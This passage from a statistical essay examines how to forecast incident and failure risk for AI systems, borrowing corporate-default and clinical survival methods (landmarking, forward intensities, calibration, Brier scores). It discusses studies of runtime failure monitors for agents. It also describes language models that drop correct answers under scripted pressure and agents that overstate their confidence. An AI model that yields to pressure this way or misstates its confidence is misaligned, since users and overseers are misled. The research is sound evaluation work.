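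Events can also influence later scores and other units' hazards, which the doubly stochastic assumption rules out. Das, Duffie and colleagues tested this assumption in *Common Failings* (2007), using largely the same default data. They divided the years from 1979 to 2004 into periods of unequal length so that the model's expected number of defaults was the same in each, for example eight. If defaults were independent once the variables were known, the actual counts would vary around eight as random arrivals do. The counts varied more than that for all five expected numbers the researchers tried.

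One default may have caused others, but the clustering could also come from a shared influence that the model omits. Das and colleagues found some evidence that growth in industrial production was such an influence, although adding it did not remove the clustering. *Corporate bond defaults are consistent with conditional independence* disputes the result. When it models the pattern of defaults within each month and estimates each hazard only from earlier data, the test no longer rejects conditional independence. The original result may therefore reflect errors in the estimated hazards, though passing the test does not prove that defaults are conditionally independent.

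This dispute matters more for the chance that many firms default together than for one firm's probability of default. Duffie and colleagues acknowledge that defaults are much less correlated in their model than in practice. A bank that relied on the model could hold too little capital for a bad year. Similarly, a regulator could have a good forecast for each of 20 AI developers and still underestimate the chance that five of them have incidents in the same year.

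Long-run levels are hard to estimate even with decades of data, because distance to default moves so slowly that the record contains few complete declines and recoveries. Xerox's target is 4.4, with a standard error of 1.4. The rough calculation gives a hazard after one year of 2.2 percent a year with that target, 3.8 percent if the target is one standard error lower (3.0), and 1.3 percent if it is one standard error higher (5.8).

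Most AI products have much shorter records, and their scores may not have a usual level to return to. If System B's score levels off at 4.2 after three months, its one-year risk of an incident is 17 percent, compared with 36 percent if the score keeps rising.

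## Predicting a fixed window directly from today's score

System B has a one-year risk of 17 percent if its score soon levels off and 36 percent if the score keeps rising. A forecaster who can't tell which will happen could avoid predicting the score's path by finding past systems with the same score and counting how many had an incident within a year.

Suppose evaluators have records of 1,000 earlier systems that each scored 3 at some point. Half then stayed at 3 and half gained 0.8 points a month, but nobody knew in advance which systems would improve. Over the next six months, about 26 of the first group and 101 of the second had an incident, or 127 in total. This gives a six-month forecast of 12.7 percent for a system that scores 3 today, the same as averaging the risk over the two paths. Evaluators don't need a model of the score, a value for b or a separate estimate of the baseline,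 because the incidents already reflect all three.

If this works, an absolute forecast doesn't require forecasting the score. The method also avoids the problem with internal scores, because it uses only scores from the start of the window, when every system was still in service.

### Landmarking

Few past systems will match a new one exactly, so in practice the analyst needs a regression that learns from systems with similar scores. Van Houwelingen (2007), in *Dynamic Prediction by Landmarking in Event History Analysis*, recommended fitting it directly to the units still at risk at a chosen time, called the landmark. For AI systems, the steps would be:

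1. Choose a landmark and a window, such as six months after release and the six months that follow.
2. Keep only the systems that are still in service at the landmark and have had no incident.
3. Give each system its latest score from before the landmark, and treat that score as fixed.
4. Stop following every system at the end of the window, so that an incident in month 13 doesn't count. Ferrer and colleagues explain that this reduces the bias that arises when the effect of the score changes over time.
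5. Fit an ordinary Cox model with the landmark as time zero, and estimate its baseline with Breslow's method.
6. Repeat the procedure at other landmarks. The analyst can keep a separate model for each one, or stack all the data sets and fit a single model whose coefficients change smoothly from one landmark to the next.

The forecast for a system with score Z is then

P(event within the window) = 1 − exp(−H0 × exp(b × Z))

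where H0 is the cumulative baseline over the window. Both H0 and b come from the landmark data.

A landmark model also freezes the score, but it estimates its baseline from what happened after the landmark, as scores kept changing. The shortcut that gave System B a risk of 5.2 percent took its baseline from a model with changing scores. If every past system gained 0.4 points a month, the landmark model's six-month cumulative baseline would be 0.0232 instead of 0.012, and its forecast for B would be 9.9 percent, matching the calculation that uses B's full path.

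De Swart, Loog and Krijthe (2025), in *A comparative study of methods for dynamic survival analysis*, found the same in simulated patients whose measurements changed in much the same way. A Cox model that used only each patient's first visit predicted almost perfectly, because its baseline hazard absorbed the shared trend.

The coefficient b has a different meaning in a landmark model. Suppose half of the past systems resembled System A, whose score stays at 4, and half resembled System B, whose score starts at 3 and rises by 0.4 a month. The B-like systems have more incidents over six months, so a landmark model would estimate b at about −0.16. A higher score today would therefore predict lower risk, even though each extra point still multiplies the hazard at any moment by 1.65. The negative coefficient would be correct for forecasting in this group but would mislead a developer who took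 it to mean that raising a system's score makes it safer.

The simplest landmark models also discard useful history. Ferrer and colleagues note that these models ignore measurement error, earlier readings and the age of the latest reading. System C, for example, had readings of 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0, and the joint model gave it a six-month risk of 9.3 percent. If the first two readings had been 1.4 and 1.8, the system would almost certainly have been on the slow path, and its risk would have been 5.0 percent. A landmark model that uses only the last reading would give 9.3 percent in both cases. That figure is the correct average for systems with a last reading of 3.0 and allows for the usual amount of noise, but the model can't distinguish the two histories.

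### Restarting the clock at every reading

Zheng and Heagerty extend the idea with partly conditional models, which measure a new survival time from the date of each reading. If System C had an incident in month 11, its readings in months 2, 4 and 6 would give survival times of nine, seven and five months. These times are not independent, because they end in the same incident. Zheng and Heagerty fit the model as if the times were independent and then correct the standard errors.

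Zheng and Heagerty's approach allows the effect of a reading to weaken as the reading gets older, which ordinary landmark models usually don't. Landmarking with a few fixed dates is a special case of their approach. They assume that the timing of readings is unrelated to the score and to the event. This assumption fails if a developer tests a system more often after an alarming result, and that system then contributes extra rows to the data. A joint model can handle such a schedule.

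Time since release may not be the best way to match new systems with old ones. In *Predicting the risk of a clinical event using longitudinal data*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) discuss a kidney disease study in which time zero was the date a patient enrolled, which means nothing to a doctor elsewhere. They instead give more weight to past patients at a similar stage of disease, a method that predicted about as well as ordinary landmarking or better. An evaluator could likewise match AI systems by capability instead of age.

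Separate landmark models can also give inconsistent forecasts. A forecast made in January for April to June should equal the April model's forecasts, averaged over the scores systems might have by then. Fitting the models separately doesn't guarantee this. Yao and colleagues accept the inconsistency as long as each forecast is close to what happens.

### A separate equation for each month ahead

Duan, Sun and Wang (2010), in *Multiperiod Corporate Default Prediction*, apply the direct approach to companies. For each number of months ahead k, they estimate a "forward intensity", which is the default hazard k months from now given only what is known today:

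f(k) = exp(a0(k) + a1(k) × x1 + a2(k) × x2 + ...)

The x's are today's values of the predictors, such as distance to default, and each k from 0 to 35 has its own coefficients. To estimate the coefficients for k = 12, the analyst takes every firm in every month, keeps those still present twelve months later, and checks which of them defaulted in the month after that. At k = 0 the equation has the same form as the hazard in Duffie and colleagues' model, and at longer horizons it replaces their simulated paths.

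Other exits, such as mergers, have their own forward intensities, and the default forecast accounts for them month by month, as Duffie and colleagues' model does. They matter because they removed 5.1 to 13.7 percent of firms each year, while defaults removed 0.3 to 3.2 percent.

The data cover 12,225 American firms from 1991 to 2010, with more than a million firm-months. Some coefficients change sign as the horizon grows. For example, large firms are less likely to default soon but more likely to default later. Duan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that size postpones default without fully preventing it. A model with the same size coefficient at every horizon could not represent this reversal.

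The investment bank Lehman Brothers, for example, had an estimated one-year default probability of 0.2 percent three years before its bankruptcy in September 2008. By June 2008 the estimate had risen to 6.6 percent, with the highest monthly risk about six months ahead. The rise was a useful warning, but one bankruptcy is not enough to tell whether 6.6 percent was the right probability.

### Direct forecasts against path models

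Duan and colleagues tested their method against Duffie and colleagues' model on 3,000 randomly chosen non-financial firms, using the same four predictors for both. The table gives accuracy ratios for 2001 to 2010, where a higher number means a better ranking. The models in the "all years" columns had been fitted to the years they were predicting, unlike those in the "to January 2001" columns.

| Horizon | Path model, all years | Direct model, all years | Path model, to January 2001 | Direct model, to January 2001 |
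|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 6 months | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 12 months | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 24 months | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 36 months | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

The two models perform similarly up to six months. Beyond a year, the path model ranks firms better in the years used to fit it and much worse in new years, while the direct model's results hardly change. Duan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The path model has more than 6,000 parameters for 3,000 firms, largely because each firm has its own targets, whereas the direct model needs 360 for a three-year forecast.

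This is good evidence against that path model but weaker evidence against path models in general, since one with fewer parameters might have predicted better. Duffie and colleagues reported an accuracy ratio of 0.70 at five years, well above their model's ratio at three years in this test. The test years differ, and Duan and colleagues point out that the original study calculated distance to default with data from the whole period, so its forecasts used some information from the future.

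Accuracy ratios measure only how well a model ranks firms. To check the level of risk, Duan and colleagues compared the predicted and actual numbers of defaults. The two were close for horizons of one and three months but diverged at longer ones. Even when fitted to the full period, the model predicted too many defaults in the early years and too few towards the end. Forecasts made without later data were particularly inaccurate after the dot-com crash and during the 2008–09 financial crisis. The direct model still ranked firms well over the decade, although its long-range probabilities were sometimes wrong.

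Simulations in medicine tend to favour the method whose assumptions were used to generate the data. According to Putter and van Houwelingen, joint models beat landmarking when the simulated data come from a joint model, but can do worse when they get the average path wrong. Bagkavos, Isakson and colleagues (2025) report a more one-sided result in *Super-efficient estimation of future conditional hazards*. Their method finds past moments when a patient's measurement was near today's value, follows the measurements forward from there, and averages the hazards at the later values.

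It beat a joint model in all 36 comparisons, half of them on the accuracy of the predicted survival curves and half on ranking. However, the simulated measurements wandered at random, while the joint model assumed that each patient's measurements followed a straight line. Two of the three simulated hazards also had a shape that the joint model could not reproduce.

The methods differ less on data from real patients. *Delayed kernels for longitudinal survival analysis and dynamic prediction* (2024) compares them on 312 people with a chronic liver disease, 140 of whom died during the study. Landmarking and joint models were about equally accurate for one-year windows, but for two- and three-year windows the joint models were slightly worse on average, and landmarking often had the lowest error. Error was the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so it reflects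 the level of risk as well as the ranking.

De Swart and colleagues predicted dementia in 1,390 people from an Alzheimer's study. Their best method combined stacked landmarks with a random survival forest, which averages many decision trees, and used only the measurements from the latest visit. Its average AUC was 0.96, meaning that a person who developed dementia had a higher predicted risk than one who did not in 96 percent of pairs. More elaborate summaries of each person's history often predicted no better than the latest measurements alone. This may be partly because those measurements included a clinical rating of dementia, which would already be high in people close to a diagnosis.

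The history was more useful when de Swart and colleagues simulated patients whose measurements rose or fell at different speeds. Predicting from the latest visit instead of the first greatly reduced the error, and a neural network that used all the visits reduced it further, especially at later landmarks. AI systems that improve at different speeds would resemble these simulated patients.

### Future paths must resemble past ones

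The direct method doesn't need a model of the score, but it assumes that scores will behave as they did in the training data. Bagkavos and colleagues explicitly assume that the distribution of future measurements depends only on the current value and the time elapsed, not on when the forecast starts. Their method tolerated mild violations of this assumption.

A change in the pace of AI development could seriously violate the assumption that new systems' scores will change as past systems' scores did. Suppose every past system gained 0.4 points a month, but new systems gain 0.8. For a new system with a score of 3, the landmark model still forecasts a risk of 9.9 percent, although the true risk is 20.1 percent. For a score of 4, it forecasts 15.8 percent, although the true risk is 30.9 percent. The model ranks the two systems correctly and gives the correct ratio between their cumulative hazards,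 1.65, but it understates both probabilities by about half.

A path model fitted to the old systems would have the same error, but its growth rate is an explicit number that an analyst can change to 0.8 after seeing a few months of faster growth. In a landmark model, the old growth rate is hidden in the baseline and can't be changed separately. Refitting the model to incident data can't capture the change until windows that include the faster growth have ended. If growth doubled in January, the first six-month windows entirely after the change would end in July.

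Adding the recent slope as a predictor helps if past systems improved at different speeds and each kept a steady pace. A landmark model trained on slopes between 0.2 and 0.6 points a month would forecast about 19 percent for a system that scores 3 and gains 0.8 a month, close to the true 20.1 percent. If every past system had gained 0.4 a month, the model could not estimate the effect of slope. If System B has been gaining 0.4 a month and its developer doubles that pace tomorrow, the recent slope is still 0.4, so the forecast stays at 9.9 percent.

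In the default data, some trends remain useful for prediction longer than others. For several predictors, Duan and colleagues included both the 12-month average and the difference between the current value and that average, which measures the trend. The trend in distance to default helped predict default at every horizon up to three years, while trends in cash, profitability and size were mostly useful only at shorter horizons. No similar study shows how long trends in AI evaluation scores remain informative.

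Conditions that no score measures must also stay the same. Duan and colleagues had to add a term for the US government's rescue of companies after September 2008, which appears to have made defaults less likely than expected from the firms' finances. A new safety law or method of attack could change the risk of AI incidents just as suddenly.

### How many completed windows are enough

A window is complete when a system has had an incident or reached the end without one. Windows cut short by censoring still help estimate risk in the early months, but only systems followed to the end provide information about the last month.

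The precision of a directly estimated probability depends mainly on the number of incidents. To estimate the risk at one score level to within about 30 percent of its value, with 95 percent confidence, an analyst needs roughly 40 incidents. That takes about 380 completed windows if the six-month risk is 10 percent, and about 4,200 if it is 1 percent. A regression needs fewer windows at each score level because it combines data from different levels, but its estimates depend on the assumed shape of the relationship between score and risk.

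Suppose evaluators have followed 50 systems for three years. Each system provides at most six separate six-month windows, so there are at most 300 in total. If the risk is 10 percent per window, evaluators would expect up to 30 incidents, which is almost enough to estimate one overall rate but too few to show how risk varies with both score and slope. If the risk is 1 percent, they would expect about three.

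Starting a new window every month increases the number of windows per system from six to 31 but adds no incidents. One incident in the middle of the record would appear in six overlapping windows.

Fitting a separate model at each landmark makes the shortage worse, because fewer units remain at later landmarks. In *A comparison of modeling approaches for static and dynamic prediction*, which predicts bloodstream infections in hospital patients with catheters, one set of separate models began to have fitting problems at day 14, and its rankings got worse relative to those of the other models. Stacking reduces this problem by sharing information between landmarks.

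More flexible methods need even more data. *Predictive Performance of Statistical and Machine Learning Survival Models with Time-Dependent Covariates* (Lu and He, 2026) found that Cox models often do as well as machine learning in moderate-sized samples if the effects are proportional, and that tree-based methods need larger samples to give stable predictions. Bagkavos and colleagues tested their own method on only 50 simulated patients and got reasonable predictions but weaker statistical inference, and they recommend larger samples.

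The number of calendar periods matters as well as the number of systems. Systems observed in the same six months share the same attackers, regulations and pace of progress, so following 50 systems for three years shows the risk in only six periods. The annual default rate in Duan and colleagues' data varied about tenfold over twenty years, so any three consecutive years could have been very misleading about the usual rate.

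The direct method is much better suited to conversations and agent runs. A window covering the next few turns or steps can end within minutes, so developers can collect thousands of them before the system changes. This also makes the method practical for monitors that warn of trouble during a run. The method is least suited to the frontier as a whole. Because the frontier is a single unit, three years provide only six completed six-month windows, and none contains a loss of human control. Even if the risk had been the same in every window, this record would rule out only risks above about 39 percent per window.

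## How to test a ranking and how to test a probability

A developer with thousands of completed windows from conversations or agent runs can compare forecasts with what happened. The comparison has to cover both discrimination, which is how well the forecasts order units by risk, and calibration, which is how closely the probabilities match observed frequencies. Both are needed because a model can order units correctly while all its probabilities are far too low. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a guide for medical researchers, treats both as essential.

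### Four forecasts divided by ten

Suppose an evaluator forecasts the six-month probability of an incident for 400 AI systems, dividing them into four groups of 100 and giving each group a different probability. The number of incidents then matches the forecasts exactly. A colleague mistakenly publishes the same forecasts with every probability divided by ten.

| Original forecast | Reduced forecast | Systems | Systems with an incident |
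|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 100 | 5 |
| 10% | 1% | 100 | 10 |
| 20% | 2% | 100 | 20 |
| 40% | 4% | 100 | 40 |

The concordance index, or C-index, measures discrimination. It pairs every system that had an incident with every system that did not, and gives the share of pairs in which the system with the incident had the higher forecast, counting ties as half. A random order scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. In this example, 75 systems had an incident and 325 did not, which makes 75 × 325 = 24,375 pairs, and the original forecasts score 0.74. Dividing every forecast by ten does not change their order, so the reduced forecasts also score 0.74.

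For a yes-or-no outcome like this one, concordance equals the AUC, which studies of AI agents usually write as AUROC. When the data include event times, concordance also uses the order of events. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that a pair then counts only if one unit has the event before observation of the other ends. For example, if a developer withdraws one model in month 3 and another model has an incident in month 5, the pair does not count, because nobody knows which would have had an incident first.

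The accuracy ratio is twice the concordance minus one, which gives 0.47 for both sets of forecasts. Duffie and colleagues' model has an accuracy ratio of 0.87 for one-year default forecasts, which corresponds to a concordance of about 0.94.

A calibration plot shows the difference between the two sets of forecasts. It plots observed frequency against forecast probability, so correct forecasts lie on the diagonal. The original forecasts lie on it, but the reduced forecasts lie far above it, because 40 percent of the systems with a forecast of 4 percent had an incident. In total, the reduced forecasts imply 7.5 incidents, but 75 happened. The expected calibration error summarises the plot as the average gap between forecast and frequency, weighted by the number of units. It is zero for the original forecasts and 0.17 for the reduced ones.

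Calibration is not sufficient either. A forecast of 18.75 percent for all 400 systems would be perfectly calibrated, but its concordance would be 0.5.

The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an incident counts as 1 and no incident as 0, so lower is better. The original forecasts score 0.134, and the constant forecast of 18.75 percent scores 0.152. The reduced forecasts score 0.177, which is worse than the constant forecast, even though the constant forecast doesn't distinguish between systems. *A Flexible Alternative to the Cox Proportional Hazards Model* gives a reference point of 0.25, which is always the score of a forecast of 50 percent for everyone. The integrated Brier score averages the score over several time points.

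Brier scores are less helpful when events are rare. If 1 percent of systems have an incident, a correct forecast of 1 percent scores 0.00990, and a forecast of 0.1 percent scores 0.00998. The second forecast is ten times too low, but its score is less than 1 percent worse. The log score, the average logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them more clearly, at −0.056 and −0.070. For serious AI incidents, an evaluator should also compare the expected number of incidents with the observed number.

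Many researchers test only the ranking. Lillelund and colleagues reviewed 92 survival-analysis papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that about 72 percent relied on measures that did not match their stated aims. Most used some form of concordance. In *The C-index illusion*, da Silva and Alvares (2026) rebuilt a published model of hard-drive failure with a reported concordance of 0.958. The observed failure risk exceeded the average prediction by 1.2 percentage points at one year and 2.1 points at three years. They added this comparison after peer review, so it was not one of their planned tests. A one-year error of 1.2 points would matter a great deal to a company that expected only 2 percent of its drives to fail in a year.

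### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts the probabilities while keeping the order of the units. In a hazard model, the simplest method is to multiply the baseline by the constant that makes the expected number of events equal the observed number. For the reduced forecasts above, multiplying every cumulative hazard by about 11.6 gives 5.6, 11.0, 20.8 and 37.6 percent. These differ slightly from the correct values because dividing every probability by ten does not divide every hazard by the same number.

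Platt scaling fits a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the forecasts, so it can correct both the level and the spread of the forecasts. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 pulls forecasts towards 50 percent, which helps correct overconfidence. Temperature scaling can't correct every error in the level, because a forecast of exactly 50 percent stays there at any temperature.

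All these methods need outcomes from completed windows, for units like those the forecasts will cover. As with direct estimates of risk, about 40 incidents are enough for a rough correction. With no incidents, the evaluator cannot estimate the correction. The evaluator also needs separate data to test the result. *Population Specific and Up to Date Cardiovascular Risk Charts* compares original, recalibrated and new scores for heart disease, and leaves out one person at a time when testing the recalibrated and new scores. Testing them on the people used for fitting would make them look too good.

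Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, used Platt scaling to recalibrate an AI agent's own statements of confidence on 201 customer-service tasks. Most of the statements were near 90, 95 or 100 percent. Recalibration changed the AUROC by only 0.01 but improved the log score by 5.67, a very large improvement, because the log score heavily penalises near-certainty about a run that then fails. Recalibration corrected the level of the agent's confidence, but the result was barely better than quoting the average success rate for every run, because the original statements contained little information about which runs would succeed.

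The correction can also be incomplete. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small "critic" model to predict whether an agent would fail, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94. They fitted a separate temperature for each of three agents, using validation data from 19 tasks. Calibration error fell from 0.245 to 0.136 for one agent and from 0.355 to 0.150 for another, but only from 0.133 to 0.129 for the third. Although the critic ranked well, its corrected probabilities were still off by 13 to 15 percentage points on average.

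A correction fitted to one version of a model may not suit the next. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) gives an example with two versions that answer 50 and 70 percent of questions correctly. A constant forecast of 60 percent looks perfectly calibrated on the pooled results, but it is off by 10 points for each version. Evaluators of AI systems that change every few months should therefore check calibration separately for each version.

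### Nine language models under pressure

The conversation study by Li and colleagues timed the first inconsistent answer in each conversation and compared several survival models on both ranking and Brier scores. Its 700 questions covered 39 subjects, and the researchers kept only conversations in which the language model's first answer was correct. They then sent up to eight scripted challenges, including "Are you sure?", an insult and a false claim of expertise. The nine language models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, but the statistical comparison doesn't depend on how capable they were.

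Li and colleagues built the changing scores by converting text into vectors that represent its meaning. One score is the distance between consecutive user prompts, another is the distance between the conversation so far and the new prompt, and a third is the total distance between consecutive prompts since the start. The survival models also included prompt length, subject, difficulty and language model. The researchers fitted the survival models to 80 percent of the conversations and tested them on the rest.

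They compared Cox models with accelerated failure time models, in which a score stretches or shrinks the time to the event instead of multiplying the hazard. The general form is

log T = μ + σ × ε

where T is the time to the event, μ depends on the scores, ε is random noise and σ sets its size. Raising μ by 0.69 doubles the typical time to failure. In the Weibull version, the survival probability is exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ = exp(μ) and k determines whether the hazard rises or falls with time.

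The table shows results on the test conversations. "Interactions" means that the effect of the drift scores could differ between language models.

| Survival model | Concordance | Integrated Brier | Brier, turn 1 | Turn 4 | Turn 7 | Turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.861 | 0.344 | 0.123 | 0.366 | 0.446 | 0.446 |
| Cox, interactions | 0.868 | 0.343 | 0.123 | 0.366 | 0.445 | 0.445 |
| Weibull | 0.874 | 0.180 | 0.123 | 0.267 | 0.120 | 0.027 |
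| Weibull, interactions | 0.869 | 0.175 | 0.118 | 0.260 | 0.118 | 0.027 |
| Log-normal | 0.872 | 0.180 | 0.122 | 0.265 | 0.116 | 0.000 |

The Cox and Weibull models rank conversations almost equally well, but the Cox models' integrated Brier scores are nearly twice as high. From the third turn on, the Cox forecasts score worse than giving every conversation a 50 percent chance of surviving. Li and colleagues attribute this to overconfident survival estimates. If 63 percent of conversations failed, a forecaster who gave each one an 83 percent chance of surviving would score about 0.44, as the Cox models do in the last two turns.

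The Weibull models' scores also need some caution, because they too are worse than 0.25 at turn 4 and are suspiciously close to perfect at turn 8. Conversations that never failed are censored at turn 8, and the standard formula, set out in *Combining heterogeneous subgroups with graph-structured variable selection priors for Cox regression*, gives no weight to a unit censored at exactly the time being scored. Only failed conversations would then count at turn 8, so a model that forecast certain failure for every conversation would score a perfect zero. The log-normal model's 0.000 may have arisen this way. Without turn 8, the averages are 0.33 for the basic Cox model and 0.20 for the basic Weibull model, so a large gap remains.

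### Does the gap come from the missing path?

In these results, models with changing scores produced good rankings but bad probabilities. The missing-path problem could explain this, but so could other differences between the Cox and Weibull models.

Li and colleagues point to the failure of proportional hazards, an assumption that the drift between consecutive prompts violated in both Cox models (p = 0.032 and 0.021). This cannot explain the Weibull models' advantage, because they make the same assumption. The Weibull hazard is k × t^(k−1) / λ^k, so the ratio of the hazards of two conversations with different values of λ is the same at every turn. An effect that changes over time is also unlikely to have caused such a large error in overall survival, because the usual baseline estimate keeps the expected number of failures close to the observed number in the fitting data.

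The difference in inputs is a more likely explanation. The Cox models used the scores at each turn, while the accelerated models used one summary of each conversation, including "aggregated drift statistics". Neither the paper's main text nor its appendices specify which turns the summaries cover. If they cover every turn up to the failure, they partly reveal the time of failure, since longer conversations have more time to accumulate drift. This could also make total drift appear protective. In the accelerated models, total drift lengthened the expected time to failure by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6, which Li and colleagues treat as confirmation that the effect is real. If the summaries cover all eight scripted prompts, they do not reveal the outcome directly, but they still contain information that a forecaster at turn 3 would not have.

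The researchers also don't explain in the appendices how they turned the Cox models' changing scores into survival curves. If they held the scores at their first-turn values, the distance between consecutive prompts would be zero by definition. The forecasts would then omit the strongest source of risk and overstate survival, as the actual forecasts did. That would be the frozen-score error, but a different mistake in the calculation could also overstate survival. The study therefore shows that a model can rank well and still give bad probabilities, but it doesn't establish that the missing score path was the cause.

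A direct test would use one fitted hazard model to make three forecasts from turn 3. The first would hold the drift scores fixed, the second would average over drift paths from earlier conversations, and the third would use the drift that actually followed. Comparing their errors would show how much accuracy is lost by not knowing the future drift, and how much of it the averaging restores. This data set suits the test because the researchers scripted the prompts, so the distances between them do not depend on the language model's answers.

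Li and colleagues also turned a Weibull model into a monitor that estimates the probability of failure within the next two turns. It raised an alarm before failure in 76 percent of the conversations that failed, and a false alarm in 19 percent of those that did not. For a simpler alarm based only on drift, the figures were 62 and 32 percent. The results cover 140 conversations, although a fifth of the data should be more than 800, and the paper does not explain the difference. Also, a live monitor could not use summaries that include later turns.

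The probability of failure after an alarm depends on the overall failure rate as well as the alarm rates. In the test, 63 percent of all conversations failed, and so did about 87 percent of those with an alarm. If only 5 percent of conversations failed in normal use and the alarm rates stayed the same, about 17 percent of those with an alarm would fail.

### Forecasting failure during agent runs

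*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* estimates the hazard at each step of an agent run. An agent can claim one point at any of 20 steps or wait until the end for two points. The 84,540 runs varied the agent's persona, whether it could see other agents' choices and whether it had to question itself before acting. About 6 percent of agents claimed at the first step, and 18 percent had claimed by the end. The hazard after the first step therefore averaged about 0.7 percent per step, so a single constant baseline would have fitted poorly. The experimental conditions stay fixed throughout a run, so a forecast from this model would not need a score path.

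Most agent monitors use signals that change over time, and they usually forecast the outcome directly. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on partial records of runs, labelled by what happened later. One version predicts failure within a set number of further steps, such as three, and another predicts failure at any later point in the run. The first version is close to landmarking because it learns from past runs that had reached a similar point.

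Longer windows gave earlier warnings but did not always catch more failures. Huang and colleagues suggest that a long window labels many steps as risky long before the failure, and that these noisier labels make it harder to choose a good alarm threshold. They set the threshold so that about 10 percent of successful runs would trigger a false alarm. Averaged across windows, the monitor then caught 56 to 93 percent of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. They call the data used to set this threshold "calibration" data, but controlling false alarms does not show that a risk score of 0.3 means a 30 percent chance of failure.

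Early warning is much harder when agents can easily change direction. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested warning signals from five open models on long research tasks. The signals were the agents' stated confidence and several measures based on the probabilities of their words. Halfway through a run, no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60. The signals stayed weak until 80 to 90 percent of the run, and stated confidence reached 0.85 only at the end. On one benchmark, 87 percent of runs included at least one abandoned line of search, so confidence in an early idea often had little to do with the final answer. Signals were more useful on command-line tasks, where actions have lasting effects and the halfway AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78.

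Li, Yu and colleagues also measured calibration on the research tasks. Halfway through, the agents' average confidence was 77 percent, but only 31 percent of runs succeeded, giving a calibration error of 0.46. At the end the error was still 0.34. At both points the error equals the gap between average confidence and the success rate, so the agents were overconfident at practically every level of confidence. The final confidence ranks the runs well but is too high, which recalibration could largely correct. Recalibrating the halfway confidence would correct its level too, but it would still distinguish poorly between runs.

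### Hard tasks and failing runs

A predictor can also get a high AUROC by recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempted two coding tasks ten times each, and solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs, although it can't predict which attempts at either task will fail.

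In their larger data sets, over 99.9 percent of the pairs used to calculate the AUROC compared different tasks or different agents. When they compared only attempts by the same agent at the same task, a predictor that used data from the run so far scored 0.52 after two turns and 0.65 after twenty on one set of coding runs. On another set, it did no better than chance through the first twenty turns. They also criticise studies that measure progress as a fraction of the completed run, because a run's final length is unknown while it is still going. A live monitor therefore could not identify the 80 or 90 percent mark at which the research agents' confidence became informative.

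A task's past failure rate can give a good probability. Across 6,727 runs by 17 models, a forecast based on the same model's other attempts at the task had a Brier score of 0.103, compared with 0.211 for a forecast based only on the current run. Combining the two forecasts raised the AUROC from 0.894 to 0.923 but left the Brier score at 0.103. Like the baseline hazard, the record of other attempts supplied the level of risk, while the current run mostly improved the ranking.

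Training can improve an agent's calibration. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small open model for stating confidence close to the eventual outcome of its run. On simulated household tasks, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Most of the improvement came from the agent recognising at the first step which tasks it would fail. It still had difficulty distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task.

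Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that accurate probabilities for single steps do not guarantee an accurate probability for the run. Suppose an agent gets each of two steps right 90 percent of the time. It gets both right 81 percent of the time if errors are independent, but 90 percent of the time if they always occur together. Hazards avoid this problem only if each one is conditional on everything that has happened so far, including that there has been no earlier failure. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend checking calibration at several points along a run. In their experiments, pooling those points hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the run.

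A test restricted to completed runs would leave out many of the cases in which a warning is most useful. In Raghu and colleagues' shopping tasks, 145 of the 308 runs they analysed stopped at the step limit without an outcome. These runs were three times as long as the completed ones and probably harder, but the agent's average confidence was nearly the same in both groups.

The studies differ in how far they tested probabilities:

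| Study | Forecast | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | First inconsistent answer | Concordance and Brier scores, but no separate calibration plot |
| Huang and colleagues | Failure within a few steps, or eventually | Ranking and alarm rates only |
| Li, Yu and colleagues | Eventual failure | AUROC and calibration error |
| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues | Eventual failure | AUROC, with Brier and log scores on one data set |
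| Hathidara | Eventual success | AUROC, calibration error and Brier score |
| Raghu and colleagues | Eventual success | AUROC and log score, before and after recalibration |
| Vasudev and colleagues | Eventual failure | AUROC and calibration error, before and after recalibration |
| Lin and colleagues | Eventual success | Calibration error at points along the run |

Only the conversation monitor and PrefixGuard forecast failure within a fixed number of turns or steps, and neither comes with a separate test of whether those short-window probabilities are correct.

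Vasudev and colleagues show how a decision can depend on the level of risk. Interrupting an agent may rescue a run that would have failed, or ruin one that would have succeeded. If p is the failure rate without interruptions, r the share of failing runs rescued and d the share of successful runs ruined, the success rate changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d

Interruptions therefore help only if the failure rate p is greater than d / (r + d). In one experiment, interruptions lowered an agent's success rate by about 26 percentage points, even though the critic had an AUROC of 0.94. In a trial of 50 household tasks with a different agent, r was about 12 percent and d about 56 percent, so the failure rate had to exceed 82 percent for interruptions to help. It was about 89 percent, and the best-supported gain in the full test was 2.8 percentage points. An estimated failure rate of 80 percent would have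 led to a decision not to interrupt, even with the same ranking of runs.

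## AI risk estimates conditional on a capability score

Developers can estimate an agent's failure rate by counting failed runs. There are no past AI-assisted epidemics to count, so researchers ask experts how likely one would be if an AI system reached a certain level of capability. The experts give absolute probabilities over a stated period, but most of these estimates are conditional on a given score and don't include a forecast of when AI systems will reach it.

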